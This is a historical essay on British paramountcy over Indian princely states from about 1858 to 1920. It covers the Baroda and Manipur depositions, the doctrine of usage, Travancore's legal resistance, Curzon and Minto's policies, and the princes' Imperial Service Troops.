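The Times of India's *Deposition of the Gaekwar of Baroda* prints the resulting proclamation. The government said it had not assumed the poisoning charge to be true. It said it was removing Malhar Rao for his "notorious misconduct", his "gross misgovernment" and his "evident incapacity" to reform, and because his return would harm his people and his state's relations with the British. It also barred his descendants from the throne, but gave him a pension from Baroda's revenues.

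Sources date the deposition anywhere from 10 to 23 April 1875, but the correct date is 23 April, when Northbrook issued the proclamation at Simla. The earliest date probably comes from newspaper reports, since The Spectator told its readers on 3 April to expect an announcement on the 10th. But an MP was still asking about the Gaekwar's suspension on the 12th, according to Hansard. Dates just before the 23rd have better explanations. The British took Malhar Rao out of Baroda on the night of the 22nd, according to the minister who answered for India in the Commons that day (Hansard), and The Spectator's *News of the Week* said Northbrook had apparently signed the decree a day or two before publishing it.

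The government let Khande Rao's widow, Jamnabai, adopt an heir, but kept the choice of heir for itself. It presented the permission to adopt as a reward for her husband's loyalty in 1857. The adoption also made the new ruler legally Khande Rao's son, almost as if Malhar Rao had never reigned. In May she adopted a twelve-year-old boy from a distant and humble branch of the family, who became Sayaji Rao III. Sir T. Madhava Rao, who had made his name governing Travancore, came from Indore to run the state as prime minister until the boy grew up.

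The Spectator had earlier suggested the bolder choice of giving the throne to an able minister such as Dinkar Rao, since the first Gaekwar had been a brigand and the dynasty was hardly older than British power. But it knew that the Viceroy would prefer "the most remote collateral", for fear of seeming to act selfishly.

### Had the British broken their word?

In July 1874 Northbrook promised Malhar Rao time until the end of 1875, but suspended him less than six months later. The Spectator thought this looked like "a breach of faith".

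Northbrook answered that he could not properly have acted sooner, because deposing Malhar Rao during the period of grace would have looked like a decision made in advance. The evidence had accumulated only after the arrest. Pelly found that Baroda had taken in 9.4 million rupees over the past year and spent 17.1 million, including 4 million in gifts, mostly to favourites and courtesans. The treasury held fewer than 2,000 rupees, while 4 million were hidden in the palace. Northbrook also cited new evidence that Malhar Rao had poisoned the old minister and caused a man's death by torture.

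The figures show that Malhar Rao was a very bad ruler, but the British knew that when they gave him time to reform, and they then took away his power to do so. An attempt to murder the Resident would have been an excellent reason to withdraw the promise, but it was the one charge that London refused to rely on. Northbrook wrote in his minute that his own recommendation had rested on the "grave suspicion" of the poisoning, together with Malhar Rao's record. The public grounds were therefore not the ones on which he had first acted, although he wrote that he accepted them without hesitation.

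In practice, the exclusion of Malhar Rao's descendants affected one baby, a son born to Lakshmibai five months after she married Malhar Rao in 1874. Northbrook thought recognising the child's claim would have greatly harmed Baroda. According to Hansard, an MP asked on 10 May 1875 whether the government would leave the succession open until Parliament had seen the papers. Jamnabai adopted Sayaji Rao by the end of that month.

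### The palace coup in Manipur

Manipur was a small hill state between Assam and Burma. Its throne passed from brother to brother before it reached the next generation, which gave the brothers reason to quarrel. The British had recognised its ruler in 1851. According to *Status of Manipur*, a history on the Manipuri website e-Pao, he was to understand that his state existed because of the British, but he could run its internal affairs himself.

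On 22 September 1890 two younger brothers of Maharaja Surchandra Singh of Manipur drove him out of his palace. Another brother, Tikendrajit, the Senapati or commander of the army, was behind the revolt. Surchandra fled to the British Residency and sent back his sword of state, against the advice of the Political Agent, Frank Grimwood. He said he was giving up the throne to go on a pilgrimage. As soon as he reached British territory, he denied that he had abdicated and asked for help to recover his throne. By then the next brother, Kulachandra, had taken it, though Tikendrajit held the real power.

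Grimwood thought the change was an improvement. His superior James Quinton, the Chief Commissioner of Assam, agreed and recognised Kulachandra as regent. The Government of India gave no opinion until 24 January 1891, when it proposed to restore Surchandra and remove Tikendrajit. Quinton objected that Surchandra was weak and would need a large British force to keep him on the throne. On 21 February the government compromised and decided to recognise Kulachandra but banish Tikendrajit.

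According to Hansard, Sir William Harcourt, a leading Liberal, compared this to accepting the restoration of Charles II and then executing General Monck, who had brought him back. Hansard also reports that Lord Ripon, a former Viceroy, told the Lords that the government had a right and even a duty to intervene, since both sides had appealed to it. He said it could have restored the old ruler or accepted the new one, but had instead chosen a course with the drawbacks of both.

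George Curzon, a future Viceroy, defended the distinction between the brothers. Kulachandra had been eight miles away during the coup and nobody accused him of planning it, while Tikendrajit had rebelled against a ruler whom the British recognised. This is a fair reason for treating them differently, but it does not explain why the government let its officers deal with Tikendrajit as a legitimate leader for five months before deciding to punish him.

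### Quinton's mission

Quinton reached Manipur on 22 March 1891 with 400 Gurkha soldiers. He planned to announce the government's decision at a durbar and to arrest Tikendrajit there if he refused to surrender. Tikendrajit said he was ill and stayed away that day and the next. He ignored an order to give himself up, and Kulachandra said he could not arrest his brother.

*extracts on Nagas from 'Assam Administration Report'* contains the fullest official account of what followed, by Major Maxwell. Early on 24 March Quinton sent troops to seize Tikendrajit at his house. The Manipuris fought back all day, until the two sides agreed to a truce in the evening. After receiving a promise of safe conduct, Quinton, Grimwood and three other officers went out to talk, taking a bugler with them. The talks failed. As they tried to leave, a crowd attacked them, and one man speared Grimwood to death. The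 Manipuris held the others for two hours, and then the public executioner beheaded them. The rest of the British force abandoned the Residency that night and retreated to Assam.

British columns advanced on Manipur from Assam and Burma and occupied its capital, Imphal, at the end of April. The government had proclaimed on 19 April that Kulachandra's authority had ended.

In London, the argument was mostly about the durbar. Harcourt and Ripon doubted that the British should ever invite a man to a ceremony in order to arrest him. Sir John Gorst, the junior minister for India, replied that this durbar was a kind of court, to which the paramount power called its subordinates to hear its orders. Sir Robert Sandeman, a well-known frontier officer, had told Gorst that he had often arrested chiefs at durbars. Gorst also denied any treachery, because Tikendrajit had known for days what was coming.

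If Gorst was right, Quinton's secrecy had achieved little beyond keeping the plan from Grimwood, who knew Tikendrajit well, until about a week before the attempt. Ripon's alternative was to tell Kulachandra openly that the British would recognise him if he removed his brother, and to offer help if he could not. This might also have failed, but it would have given Kulachandra a reason to cooperate.

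Gorst did the government more harm when he tried to explain why Tikendrajit had to be removed. He told the Commons that the removal was purely political, that Tikendrajit was able, popular and independent, and that governments had always preferred "docile and unpretending mediocrity". The Spectator reported that Lord Cross, the Secretary of State, disowned this explanation in the Lords. But Quinton had warned Calcutta that Tikendrajit was the most popular of the brothers and might stir up rebellion, so Gorst had probably described at least part of the motive.

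### The trials and international law

A special court of British officers sentenced Tikendrajit, Kulachandra and an elderly general named Thangal to death. Their counsel argued that Manipur was an independent state, so its rulers could not be guilty of waging war against the Queen. He added that they had been entitled to fight back when the British attacked Tikendrajit's house without declaring war.

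The Viceroy, Lord Lansdowne, refused to let counsel for the condemned princes appear before him. When an MP asked what law or precedent allowed this, a minister answered, according to Hansard, that the government was "not tied by precedent, ordinance, or statute" in dealing with the princes. In saying so, he conceded most of the critics' case against the trials. Lansdowne commuted Kulachandra's sentence to transportation for life, but on 13 August the British publicly hanged Tikendrajit and Thangal at Imphal. Somi Roy, who translated a Manipuri novel about these events, quotes a foreign protest that soldiers had been "hanged like ordinary murderers".

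On 21 August the government published its answer to the defence, which the Indian States Committee later reprinted as a leading statement of British supremacy. The argument went roughly as follows:

1. Manipur was a subordinate and protected state that owed submission to the paramount power.
2. The paramount power could remove any objectionable person from such a state by a simple administrative order.
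3. The order to arrest Tikendrajit was therefore lawful, and resisting it was like resisting a policeman with a magistrate's warrant.
4. Armed resistance was rebellion, so the accused could not plead self-defence, and the British could punish both them and the state.

To rule out the claim of independence, the government declared that "the principles of international law have no bearing upon the relations" between itself and the princely states. It explained that British supremacy implied their subordination.

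Earlier British authorities had not assumed this. An English court had treated the Company and the Nawab of the Carnatic as independent states in 1793, and Dalhousie had thought in 1855 that international law forbade him to seize Awadh. The 1891 statement applied to every princely state, including those with treaties. Lawyers and officials kept arguing about it in much smaller matters. Saksena's *Jousting Over Jurisdiction* begins with one of these, the British rules on catching wild elephants in the state of Keonjhar.

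The government did not need so broad a doctrine to punish the killing of Quinton and his companions, because they were prisoners who had come out under a truce, and killing them would have been a crime even in a war between equals. It needed the doctrine to treat the fighting earlier that day as a crime, since Tikendrajit's men were then defending his house. The second step is the weakest. Manipur's subordination shows that the British could choose between rival maharajas, as they had long done, but it does not obviously follow that they could banish anyone they liked without a hearing, especially after telling Manipur's ruler in 1851 that he could manage his own internal affairs.

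### Annex or restore?

Manipur was the hardest test so far of the promise not to annex, because Canning had made his guarantees conditional on loyalty, and Manipur's leaders had fought British troops and killed a Chief Commissioner.

The historian Gangmumei Kamei writes in *Colonial policy and practice in Manipur* (2025) that most British officials in India wanted to annex Manipur. Lansdowne asked his council whether the state had rebelled and whether the Queen's proclamation of 1858 still left him a moral right to take it. The council answered yes to both. Sir William Ward, the new Chief Commissioner of Assam, recommended annexation after consulting Maxwell, who had succeeded Grimwood. They thought annexation would restore British prestige and warn other states, and that the government would not lose money by it. They also argued that the hill people, a third of the population, needed protection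 from the raja and would welcome British rule.

Lansdowne rejected calls to annex Manipur. He was an imperialist by conviction, but he worried about the effect on other princes and knew that the Queen opposed further annexations. Cross had also told Parliament that the government did not favour annexation.

Ward then proposed two candidates for the throne. One was Surchandra's son, a boy of twelve who had taken no part in the rebellion. The other was Churachand, aged five, the great-grandson of a raja who had ruled in the 1840s. The government chose Churachand because he would be free from the influence of the ex-Maharaja's family.

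The Government of India announced the restoration on 21 August, the day it published its statement on international law. Kamei prints the proclamation, which declared that Manipur had become "liable to the penalty of annexation" and that the Queen had chosen to "forego" her right. Canning had used the same method on Awadh's talukdars in 1858. In September the British gave Churachand a sanad that made him Raja, with a salute of eleven guns. The throne would now pass to the eldest son rather than from brother to brother, and the Government of India had to approve every new ruler.

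### The two depositions compared

| | Baroda, 1875 | Manipur, 1891 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated grounds | misconduct, misgovernment and incapacity | armed rebellion and the murder of British officers |
| Warning | about seventeen months to reform, of which he had less than six | none |
| Hearing | public commission, half of it Indian, which London set aside | special court of British officers |
| Fate of those removed | exile in Madras on a pension | Kulachandra transported, Tikendrajit hanged |
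| Successor | boy of twelve, adopted by a former ruler's widow | boy of five from another branch of the family |
| Basis of his title | existing treaties and the sanad of 1862 | a new sanad |
| New burdens | none in the treaties | fine of 250,000 rupees, yearly tribute of 50,000, disarmament |

The British took much more trouble over procedure in Baroda than in Manipur. They gave Malhar Rao a public inquiry whose members included princes, but could not use its result. In Manipur they avoided this embarrassment by treating the case as a rebellion from the start. Neither procedure bound the government, and it had no general rule offering a prince an inquiry before deposition until 1920.

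The limits on the two restored states differed because the offences were different. In Baroda the government blamed one man, so it had no good reason to punish the state. Pelly wanted to impose territorial and other conditions, but *The Baroda Crisis of 1873–77* records that the government refused. The main institutional change was on the British side, where Calcutta continued to supervise Baroda after taking over that role from Bombay. In Manipur the government held the whole state responsible, as it had said it could in its statement of August 1891.

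Both new rulers were children, so the British gained years of control in both states. At Baroda, Madhava Rao governed under a British agent's instructions until Sayaji Rao took power in 1881. In Manipur, British officers ran the state themselves until 1907, beginning with Maxwell, who had wanted to annex it. Maxwell was judge, head of the police and head of the administration. His government introduced a yearly house tax of two rupees in the valley and three in the hills, where he and Ward had expected people to welcome British rule.

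## How far Britain interfered in the states, 1858 to 1920

Interference here means any British act that took a decision inside a state away from its ruler but let him keep his throne and his dynasty keep its land. The British seldom ran a whole state themselves, though they did in Manipur. More often they took over particular decisions and left the rest to the ruler.

### The tools of interference

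The mildest tool was advice from the Resident. Many princes had promised by treaty to follow it, and they knew that he also reported on them. Sometimes the advice was in effect an order. In the 1870s the government decided that a state trying a European British subject must consult the political officer at its court and do as he advised. In Central India a class of smaller chiefs had to send the political officer every sentence of death or life imprisonment for approval. *The Relations of the Government of India with the Indian States, 1858-1918* records that in 1865 one of these chiefs, the Raja of Jhabua, allowed the mutilation of a thief who had robbed a temple. The British fined him 10,000 rupees and took away his gun salute.

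Control of successions gave Britain influence long before a ruler died. Since no heir could lawfully reign until the British recognised him, a prince with a doubtful heir, or an heir with a rival, had a strong reason to stay on good terms with the Resident. In 1917 the government relaxed this rule a little and accepted that a natural heir in the direct line succeeded "as a matter of course".

When a child inherited a state, the British arranged for someone to govern during his minority. They could then make changes that he would find hard to undo. The Indian States Committee heard that officials had pressed states to close their mints "especially during minorities", and that these temporary governments had given away princes' rights. The boy, meanwhile, studied under an English tutor or at one of the new colleges for princes, where the British hoped he would come to favour the kind of government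 they were setting up in his state.

The British could also choose an adult ruler's ministers. In Baroda a treaty entitled them to a say in choosing the chief minister, and in Hyderabad they had a say in practice. If a ruler governed badly enough, they could put a council in charge and leave him with little more than his title.

Agreements on railways, salt and coinage took smaller powers from many more rulers. The main line from Delhi to Bombay crossed 68 frontiers, and the British wanted one set of courts along all of it. States usually gave the land for railways without cash payment. On the important lines they also lost the right to police the track and try cases there, so a prince might have no authority over a theft at a station in his own state.

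Salt was a government monopoly in British India, and cheap salt from the states would have undercut it. The British therefore paid states to stop making salt, and Lord Lytton, Viceroy from 1876 to 1880, acquired the main sources in Rajputana. The princes later complained that they had signed under pressure and been paid too little. The Indian States Committee replied that nobody could now tell whether the payments had been fair. It also defended the pressure on states to use the imperial currency, and mentioned one state that had damaged its trade by manipulating its coinage.

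Some of these changes clearly helped the states' subjects. A trader whose goods disappeared between Delhi and Bombay, for example, needed to know which court to sue in. But the ruler lost the same powers whether or not a change was useful, and had little chance of getting them back.

### Closer supervision, 1860 to 1889

Canning allowed for interference only in fairly serious cases. In his despatch of 30 April 1860, he kept the power to take temporary charge of a state and the right to correct abuses that threatened part of the country with "anarchy or disturbance". He was trying to reassure the princes, so he had good reason to be cautious. His successors at first kept to much the same policy. In 1864 Sir Charles Wood ruled that even the petty chiefs of Kathiawar had a "modified form of sovereignty", and that British law did not apply in their territory, although British officers already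 tried criminal cases there.

Britain tightened its supervision around 1870, when the Raja of Alwar, in Rajputana, provoked a revolt by his nobles. Lord Mayo, then Viceroy, asked the Raja of Jaipur and a British officer to mediate. When they failed, he handed the state's government to a board of leading nobles, with the British agent as president. The Company had promised in its 1803 treaty with Alwar not to "interfere with the country". *The Relations of the Government of India with the Indian States* calls the intervention perhaps the clearest case of moral considerations overriding a treaty.

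The chapter attributes the general change partly to better communications. In the Company's time, news of an atrocity might reach Calcutta months later, if at all. With the telegraph, railways and newspapers, the government heard in time to act. Officials were also improving the administration of British India, and conduct that an earlier generation had accepted with regret now shocked them.

In Kashmir, Britain interfered mainly because it feared Russia. The British had sold the state to its first maharaja in 1846 without appointing a Resident. Lord Northbrook wanted to send one in 1873, as Russia advanced through Central Asia, but London refused. Lord Ripon's government decided to appoint one in 1884, and a Resident took up the post the next year, when the reigning maharaja died. In 1889 the Resident obtained letters that seemed to show the new ruler, Pratap Singh, intriguing with Russia.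 The government did not take the letters very seriously, but it accepted what it called his resignation and set up a council of regency, giving maladministration as the reason. The resignation applied only to his powers, and he remained Maharaja until 1925.

### The doctrine of usage

Officials justified going beyond the treaties by appealing to usage, meaning the way the British and the states had actually dealt with each other. The doctrine grew out of a minute that Sir Henry Maine wrote about Kathiawar in 1864. Saksena traces how three officials developed it: Sir Charles Aitchison, Charles Lewis Tupper and Sir William Lee-Warner. Their argument went roughly as follows:

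1. Sovereignty is a bundle of separate powers, such as making war, passing laws and trying criminals. Two governments can divide these powers between them.
2. Which government holds a particular power is a question of fact.
3. Treaties are evidence of the facts, but so is long practice. If a ruler has accepted a practice for years, it shows where the power now lies, even if his treaty says otherwise.
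4. States in a similar position have similar relations with the British, so practice in one is evidence of what the British may do in the others.

The third step could change a ruler's own treaty, and the fourth could bind him by something that had happened in another state. Tupper collected the government's decisions into a four-volume manual, *Indian Political Practice* (1895), which officials used much as lawyers use reported cases. The manual was confidential, and in 1928 the government would not show it even to the lawyers arguing the princes' case before the Indian States Committee.

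Lee-Warner defended usage in *The Native States of India*. He conceded that a treaty could not strictly bind a state that had not signed it. But he thought custom gradually wore down all treaties, a process he called "the fretting action of consuetudinary law". He compared the government's decisions about the states to court judgments, which affect what an Act of Parliament means in practice. Where treaties and usage conflicted over who held a power, he thought usage "the more cogent".

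His best argument was that usage also protected weak states, since most states had no treaty. He gave the example of the Mahi Kanta, a group of tiny states in Gujarat where families divided their land among their heirs. One small chiefship, Magona, had split into twelve shares. By 1910 only twenty-eight chiefs in the group could still run their own courts, and British officers judged cases for the rest. The British had little formal reason to keep treating these fragments as states, but they did so because they always had, and the land stayed outside British India.

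Sir Leslie Scott and four other barristers argued against usage as a source of British powers in a legal opinion for the princes, which the Indian States Committee printed in 1929. They argued that each state had its own contract with the Crown, so if one state gave up a power, that did not show that its neighbour had done the same. A ruler who let the British do something once had permitted only that act. If anything, their asking him showed that they needed his permission. The barristers were especially doubtful of practices that began during a ruler's minority, when the British were in effect consenting to their own requests.

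The Committee rejected most of this. It said the relationship had never rested on contract alone, and that usage had filled gaps in old treaties, for instance over who should govern when a ruler was still a child. It tried to define the limits of British supremacy and gave up, concluding that "Paramountcy must remain paramount". This was candid, but it left princes unable to know in advance which of their powers were safe.

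Both sides were partly right. Without usage, many small states would have had little evidence that they were states at all. But under the doctrine, a ruler's silence counted as agreement, when he may have thought it unwise to quarrel with the government whose recognition his heir would need.

### How Travancore argued back

In 1877 the government said that long practice could count against either side, "whether that party be the British Government or the Native State". But in an earlier dispute with Travancore, in the far south, the British had not accepted this principle when practice favoured the state.

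John Liddell, a commercial agent in Travancore, petitioned the Governor of Madras in September 1868 after a Travancore court convicted him of theft. He argued that only British Indian courts could try a European British subject. The year before, the Governor-General had given the High Court at Madras power over European British subjects in Travancore. The Madras government asked for Liddell's release.

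T. Madhava Rao, Travancore's chief minister, refused. He quoted the international lawyers Henry Wheaton and Emer de Vattel to argue that a state has full authority over everyone in its territory unless it agrees otherwise, and Travancore had not agreed. He also found an 1837 government letter stating that Europeans living in the princely states were subject to local law unless they were British officials. J. D. Mayne, a leading Madras barrister, added that Parliament could no more take away the powers of a Travancore court than those of a court in France.

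These arguments persuaded most of the council at Madras, which withdrew its demand. Even Maine admitted that Travancore was right in theory, but he advised the government to point out practical reasons for sending Europeans to Madras for trial. In August 1871 the government announced that it would not allow any state to try a European British subject under its own laws and procedure. It got round the letter of 1837 by saying that later legislation had put the question "on a different footing".

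Travancore kept protesting, and the British Resident there took its side. In 1874 the government agreed to a compromise. European Christian judges in Travancore's service could try minor cases and send serious ones to the state's own high court. The government said it had made this exception because Travancore's administration was "enlightened and progressive". Travancore's resistance preserved part of its power, but it also gave officials a rule to use against other states, because Tupper later put the Liddell case in his manual as a precedent.

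Historians disagree about how much such legal arguments mattered. By Saksena's account, Lauren Benton argues that British officials invented a special "imperial law" for places like the princely states, flexible enough that officials could suspend ordinary legal rules when these became inconvenient. Saksena thinks this leaves out the princes' ministers, who developed a rival theory of undivided sovereignty over everyone in a territory and used it to protect their states' powers and build up their administrations.

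The Liddell case gives some support to both. The government changed the rules when it was losing the argument, as Benton would expect. But it also spent six years answering Travancore's letters and finally made some concessions, which it need not have done if legal arguments had counted for nothing. Travancore probably also benefited from Madhava Rao's earlier reforms of its finances, schools and public works, which the British admired. A state with a worse reputation might have made the same arguments and failed.

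### Princes trained and then neglected

Ministers like Madhava Rao could protect a state from the British, but they could also leave its ruler with little to do. Keen, who studied the years from 1870 to 1909, finds that British officials supervised a young prince's education and reorganised his government while he was growing up, but often neglected him once he took power. Residents had little official encouragement to keep guiding him as an adult.

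Keen thinks that the Residents had two conflicting jobs. They had to turn the prince into a responsible ruler and give his state an efficient administration. Efficient administration was easier, and able ministers and trained clerks could provide it without the prince. A prince who felt shut out might turn to palace favourites and build a second administration that he could control. The British then complained of intrigue and misrule. Keen cites the historian Robin Jeffrey, who thinks that the princes' impossible position caused much of this "misrule".

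Her study includes Pudukkottai, a small state in the south. A. Sashiah Sastri, who had carried on Travancore's protest in the Liddell case, was its chief minister from 1878 to 1894. Martanda Tondaiman became raja as a boy in 1886. An English tutor brought him up while Sastri ran the state, and Martanda took power in 1894. As an adult he spent much of his time in Europe, and in 1915 he married an Australian. Keen dates his abdication to 1920. His own tastes may explain this as much as British neglect does. Still, the British had supervised his upbringing for eight years without producing a ruler who wanted to live in his state.

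*The Relations of the Government of India with the Indian States* finds that British control grew steadily closer until 1905. This is easier to reconcile with Keen's account if control grew mainly through minority governments, railway agreements and precedents, which did not require anyone to guide an adult ruler from day to day. Keen also cautions that the British did not always get their way. They had few officers in the states and needed the princes' loyalty, so they had to negotiate.

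### Curzon and Berar

Keen treats Lord Curzon, Viceroy from 1899 to 1905, as the exception to this neglect, and the Indian States Committee thought that interference peaked under him. This was partly because several states could not cope with the great famine of 1899. The British took over their relief work to save lives and to stop starving people from wandering into British India.

In a speech at Gwalior in November 1899, Curzon called the princes his colleagues in governing India and told them that they had to earn their position by working for their subjects. The next year he issued a circular requiring them to get the government's permission before travelling to Europe, because he thought too many of them were spending their subjects' money abroad. Many princes resented the circular because it treated them like officials asking for leave.

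Curzon's most important bargain with a prince concerned Berar, which the British had managed for the Nizam of Hyderabad since 1853. The Nizam was entitled to any surplus revenue and still wanted the province back. In 1902 Curzon went to Hyderabad and settled the matter with him in person. The Nizam leased Berar to the British permanently for a fixed rent of 2.5 million rupees a year, and they confirmed that he was still its sovereign. The next year the British put Berar under the same administration as the neighbouring Central Provinces.

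The lease changed little for the people of Berar, but with it the Nizam gave up the hope of recovering the territory. His son later asked for Berar back, arguing that Curzon had unfairly pressured his father. Scott and his colleagues wrote that when a weak state gives up territory under compulsion, the result is "an annexation in reality though not in form". Hyderabad had declined to let Scott represent it, but if its complaint was true, this description fits Berar rather well.

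In March 1926 the Viceroy, Lord Reading, refused to reopen the Nizam's dispute with the British. The Nizam had written that his government and the British stood on the same level except in foreign affairs. Reading answered that no Indian ruler could claim to negotiate with the British "on an equal footing". This answer was awkward for his argument that the agreement of 1902 was a fair bargain that had ended the dispute, because it meant that the two parties had never been equals.

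### Minto and the promise of an inquiry

Lord Minto, Curzon's successor, moved away from Curzon's approach in a speech at Udaipur on 3 November 1909. He said that British policy was "with rare exceptions, one of non-interference" in the states' internal affairs. He wanted political officers to treat each state according to its own treaties and customs, to avoid general rules, and not to force British methods on a state while its ruler was a minor. He came close to rejecting Tupper's use of precedents.

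Minto needed the princes' help. Nationalist agitation had spread in British India since Curzon divided Bengal in 1905, and some nationalists had turned to bombs and assassination. Minto had asked the leading princes how to stop sedition from spreading in their states. He was also introducing reforms that gave elected Indians a larger part in British India's legislatures, and wanted conservative allies to balance them. Princes whom the Residents were constantly correcting would have made poor allies.

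Minto's exceptions still covered a good deal. He said Britain was responsible for the "general soundness" of the states' administration because it protected them, and he kept control of railways, telegraphs and other imperial services. He mainly promised to use British power less often and did not give any of it up.

The princes' help in the First World War strengthened their case for firmer rules on interference. In 1918 Edwin Montagu, the Secretary of State, and Lord Chelmsford, the Viceroy, recommended commissions of inquiry and an agreed code of political practice. The next year officials and princes began to discuss twenty-three kinds of case in which the states complained of unjustified interference. Robert Holland, speaking for the government as acting head of the Political Department, admitted to them that it had not always asked for rulers' consent to new doctrines. He said that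 the resulting body of usage had developed with good intentions but in a way that was "to some extent arbitrary". Scott later made much the same complaint.

On 29 October 1920 the government issued two resolutions. In the first, it promised to offer a prince a commission of inquiry before deposing him or reducing his powers for misrule. The second covered ordinary disputes between a state and the government, for which the Viceroy could appoint a judge to sit with one nominee from each side. If the Viceroy rejected their findings, the Secretary of State would decide. By 1929 nobody had used this second procedure.

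The promise of an inquiry gave a prince more protection than Manipur's rulers had in 1891, because he could at least answer the charges. But a commission could only advise, as in Baroda in 1875, and the government could still reject its advice. The Indian States Committee counted eighteen states in which the British had actively interfered over the previous ten years, and three rulers who had lost their powers.

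The prospect of an inquiry could also make a prince give up his throne. In 1925 men from Indore murdered a Bombay merchant while trying to abduct a dancer who had left the Maharaja's court. The government offered the Maharaja, Tukoji Rao Holkar III, a commission of inquiry, and in 1926 he abdicated in favour of his son instead of facing it.

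## The princes' soldiers in imperial service

The British began using the princes as military allies twenty years before Lord Minto sought them as political allies. From 1889, some of the larger states kept part of their armies ready to fight beside the Indian Army, the British government's force in India. The British called these units the Imperial Service Troops.

### Armies the British did not trust

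The rebellion had shown that a state's army could help the British, as Patiala's did, or endanger them, as the two armies at Gwalior did. An expedition from Alwar did both. According to the official account, *A History of the Imperial Service Troops of Native States* (Beatson, 1903), Alwar's dying ruler sent 1,200 men and four guns to help the British at Agra in August 1857. When mutineers met the force on the road, the gunners and the other Muslim soldiers deserted, and the Rajputs who stayed lost 55 men.

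The British therefore closely watched the size of these armies. They rewarded Sindhia of Gwalior for his loyalty by letting him have 5,000 infantry and 36 guns, only four guns more than before. In 1885 they returned his fortress and allowed him more infantry, but forbade him to add to his regular cavalry. They trusted Holkar of Indore even less. The India Forum's *India’s Princes, the Ingenious Rebels against the Crown* quotes confidential letters in which officials called his disloyalty "notorious".

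Yet many treaties entitled the British to call on these armies. Jodhpur promised in 1818 to supply 1,500 horsemen whenever the British required them, and its whole army if necessary. Few of these forces were ready for a modern war. In 1889, for example, Alwar had some 6,300 soldiers and 272 guns, but fewer than two artillerymen for each gun.

### The Russian scare

In March 1885 a Russian force defeated an Afghan army at Panjdeh, on Afghanistan's northern border. This alarmed the British, who had long feared a Russian invasion through Afghanistan (Live History India, *The Indian Army*). Many princes offered their troops and money. The crisis passed, but in 1887 the Nizam of Hyderabad offered 2 million rupees for frontier defences and, as George Curzon later told the Commons, "in time of war, his sword" (Hansard). Other princes then made their own offers.

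Lord Dufferin, the Viceroy, sent Major Howard Melliss to inspect the states' armies. A committee that included Sir Frederick Roberts, the Commander-in-Chief, then drew up a plan, and Dufferin announced it to the Punjab's princes at Patiala on 17 November 1888. He declined the princes' money as neither necessary nor "in all respects desirable". Instead, he asked the states with the best soldiers to make some of those soldiers fit to fight beside British troops.

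Accepting money would have left the princes' armies as they were. Dufferin's plan gave the British a reserve they did not have to pay for, and a reason to inspect forces they had worried about for thirty years. He also had a foreign audience in mind. He told the princes that their 1885 offers had produced "a very striking effect in other countries". He presumably meant Russia above all.

### How the scheme worked

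Each ruler recruited and paid the troops and appointed their officers. The troops lived in his state and remained part of his army. The British lent Indian drill instructors and appointed a few British officers to advise and inspect the troops. Dufferin planned to base these British officers in British territory and have them visit the states in turn. By 1903 some had their headquarters inside the states, at Gwalior and in Kashmir, but their job was still to supervise, and the ruler's own officers commanded the troops in peacetime. In war the troops served under British generals, with British "special service officers" attached to their units.

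This differed from the two older kinds of force for which the British had made princes pay.

| | Subsidiary force | Contingent | Imperial Service Troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Hyderabad, 1798 | Gwalior, 1844 | Patiala, 1889 |
| Whose troops | the Company's | a separate force that the British imposed | the ruler's own |
| Who paid | the ruler, in cash or land | the ruler, in cash or land | the ruler |
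| Who commanded in peacetime | British officers | British officers | the ruler's officers |

A ruler had much more control over his Imperial Service Troops than over a subsidiary force, which could be used against him even though he paid for it. As a precaution, the British trained only part of each state's army and supplied the weapons themselves. The infantry received Snider rifles, which the British army had begun to replace in 1871. If a state turned hostile, its best regiments would have had older rifles than the British troops they faced.

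Dufferin had promised not to ask any state for more troops than it could afford, but some still struggled. Bahawalpur could not find enough recruits among its own subjects, so in 1901 it replaced its cavalry and infantry with a camel transport corps. Faridkot's 50 horsemen and 150 infantry were too few to be useful on campaign, so they became a company of military engineers. Mysore turned half of its planned 1,200 cavalry into transport.

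| Date | Strength |
|---|---|
| Forecast after Dufferin's speech | 15,000 from the Punjab, Kashmir and Rajputana, and 25,000 once other states joined |
| First offers that the British accepted | about 18,000 cavalry and infantry |
| 1903 | 15,434 fighting men and 2,187 transport men, from 23 states |
| July 1914 | about 20,000 |

The first three rows come from Beatson and the last from 1914-1918-online's *Warfare 1914-1918 (India)*. The scheme never reached the size its planners had expected.

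### Small wars, 1891 to 1903

Kashmir's troops were the first to fight, in 1891, against the small mountain states of Hunza and Nagar on its northern frontier. They fought again in 1895, when the British sent an expedition to relieve their garrison at Chitral. Gwalior's transport corps mobilised for that campaign in two days, with 456 ponies and 198 carts. Kashmir's soldiers faced much of the early danger, and nearly all the men on Beatson's list of holders of the Indian Order of Merit, a medal for bravery, were from Kashmir's forces.

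The scheme had its first large test on the North-West Frontier in 1897–98. Major-General Elles, who commanded against the Mohmand tribes, reported that the states' troops had "proved their fitness to fight in the first line" and that he had used them just as he used regular Indian troops. A British general had political reasons to praise the princes' men, but Elles also gave a specific example. Patiala's infantry had covered a brigade's retreat under fire, and the 3rd Brigade's commander had drawn his attention to their good service.

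When the British sent an army to China in 1900, so many states offered troops that the Viceroy had to decline most of the offers. Units from Alwar, Bikaner, Jodhpur and Maler Kotla went. Maharaja Ganga Singh of Bikaner led his own regiment, but went home when it became clear that little fighting remained.

His camel corps saw much harder fighting in Somaliland in 1903. On 22 April, 47 of its men were in a column of about 200 when a much larger force attacked it in thick bush. The fighting lasted four hours. The Bikaner men covered the retreat and charged with the bayonet, losing their adjutant and two others.

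### The First World War

Britain declared war in August 1914 on behalf of the whole empire, including India. According to 1914-1918-online, all twenty-seven states with Imperial Service Troops put them at the Viceroy's disposal. The Tribune's *Maharajas helped British in WW I* lists ten states whose units the government chose within days.

The Long, Long Trail's *Despatch from India in March 1919* (1919) reprints a report in which General Sir Charles Monro, the Commander-in-Chief, described where the princes' soldiers served. A cavalry brigade and an infantry brigade went to Egypt, where the British expected an Ottoman attack on the Suez Canal. Jodhpur's lancers went to France. Other units went to East Africa, where three battalions served for three years before the army sent them home to rest. In 1918 the government needed more men and, with the rulers' agreement, turned some of the states'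 battalions into temporary units of the Indian Army, as the old distinction between the princes' troops and its own began to blur.

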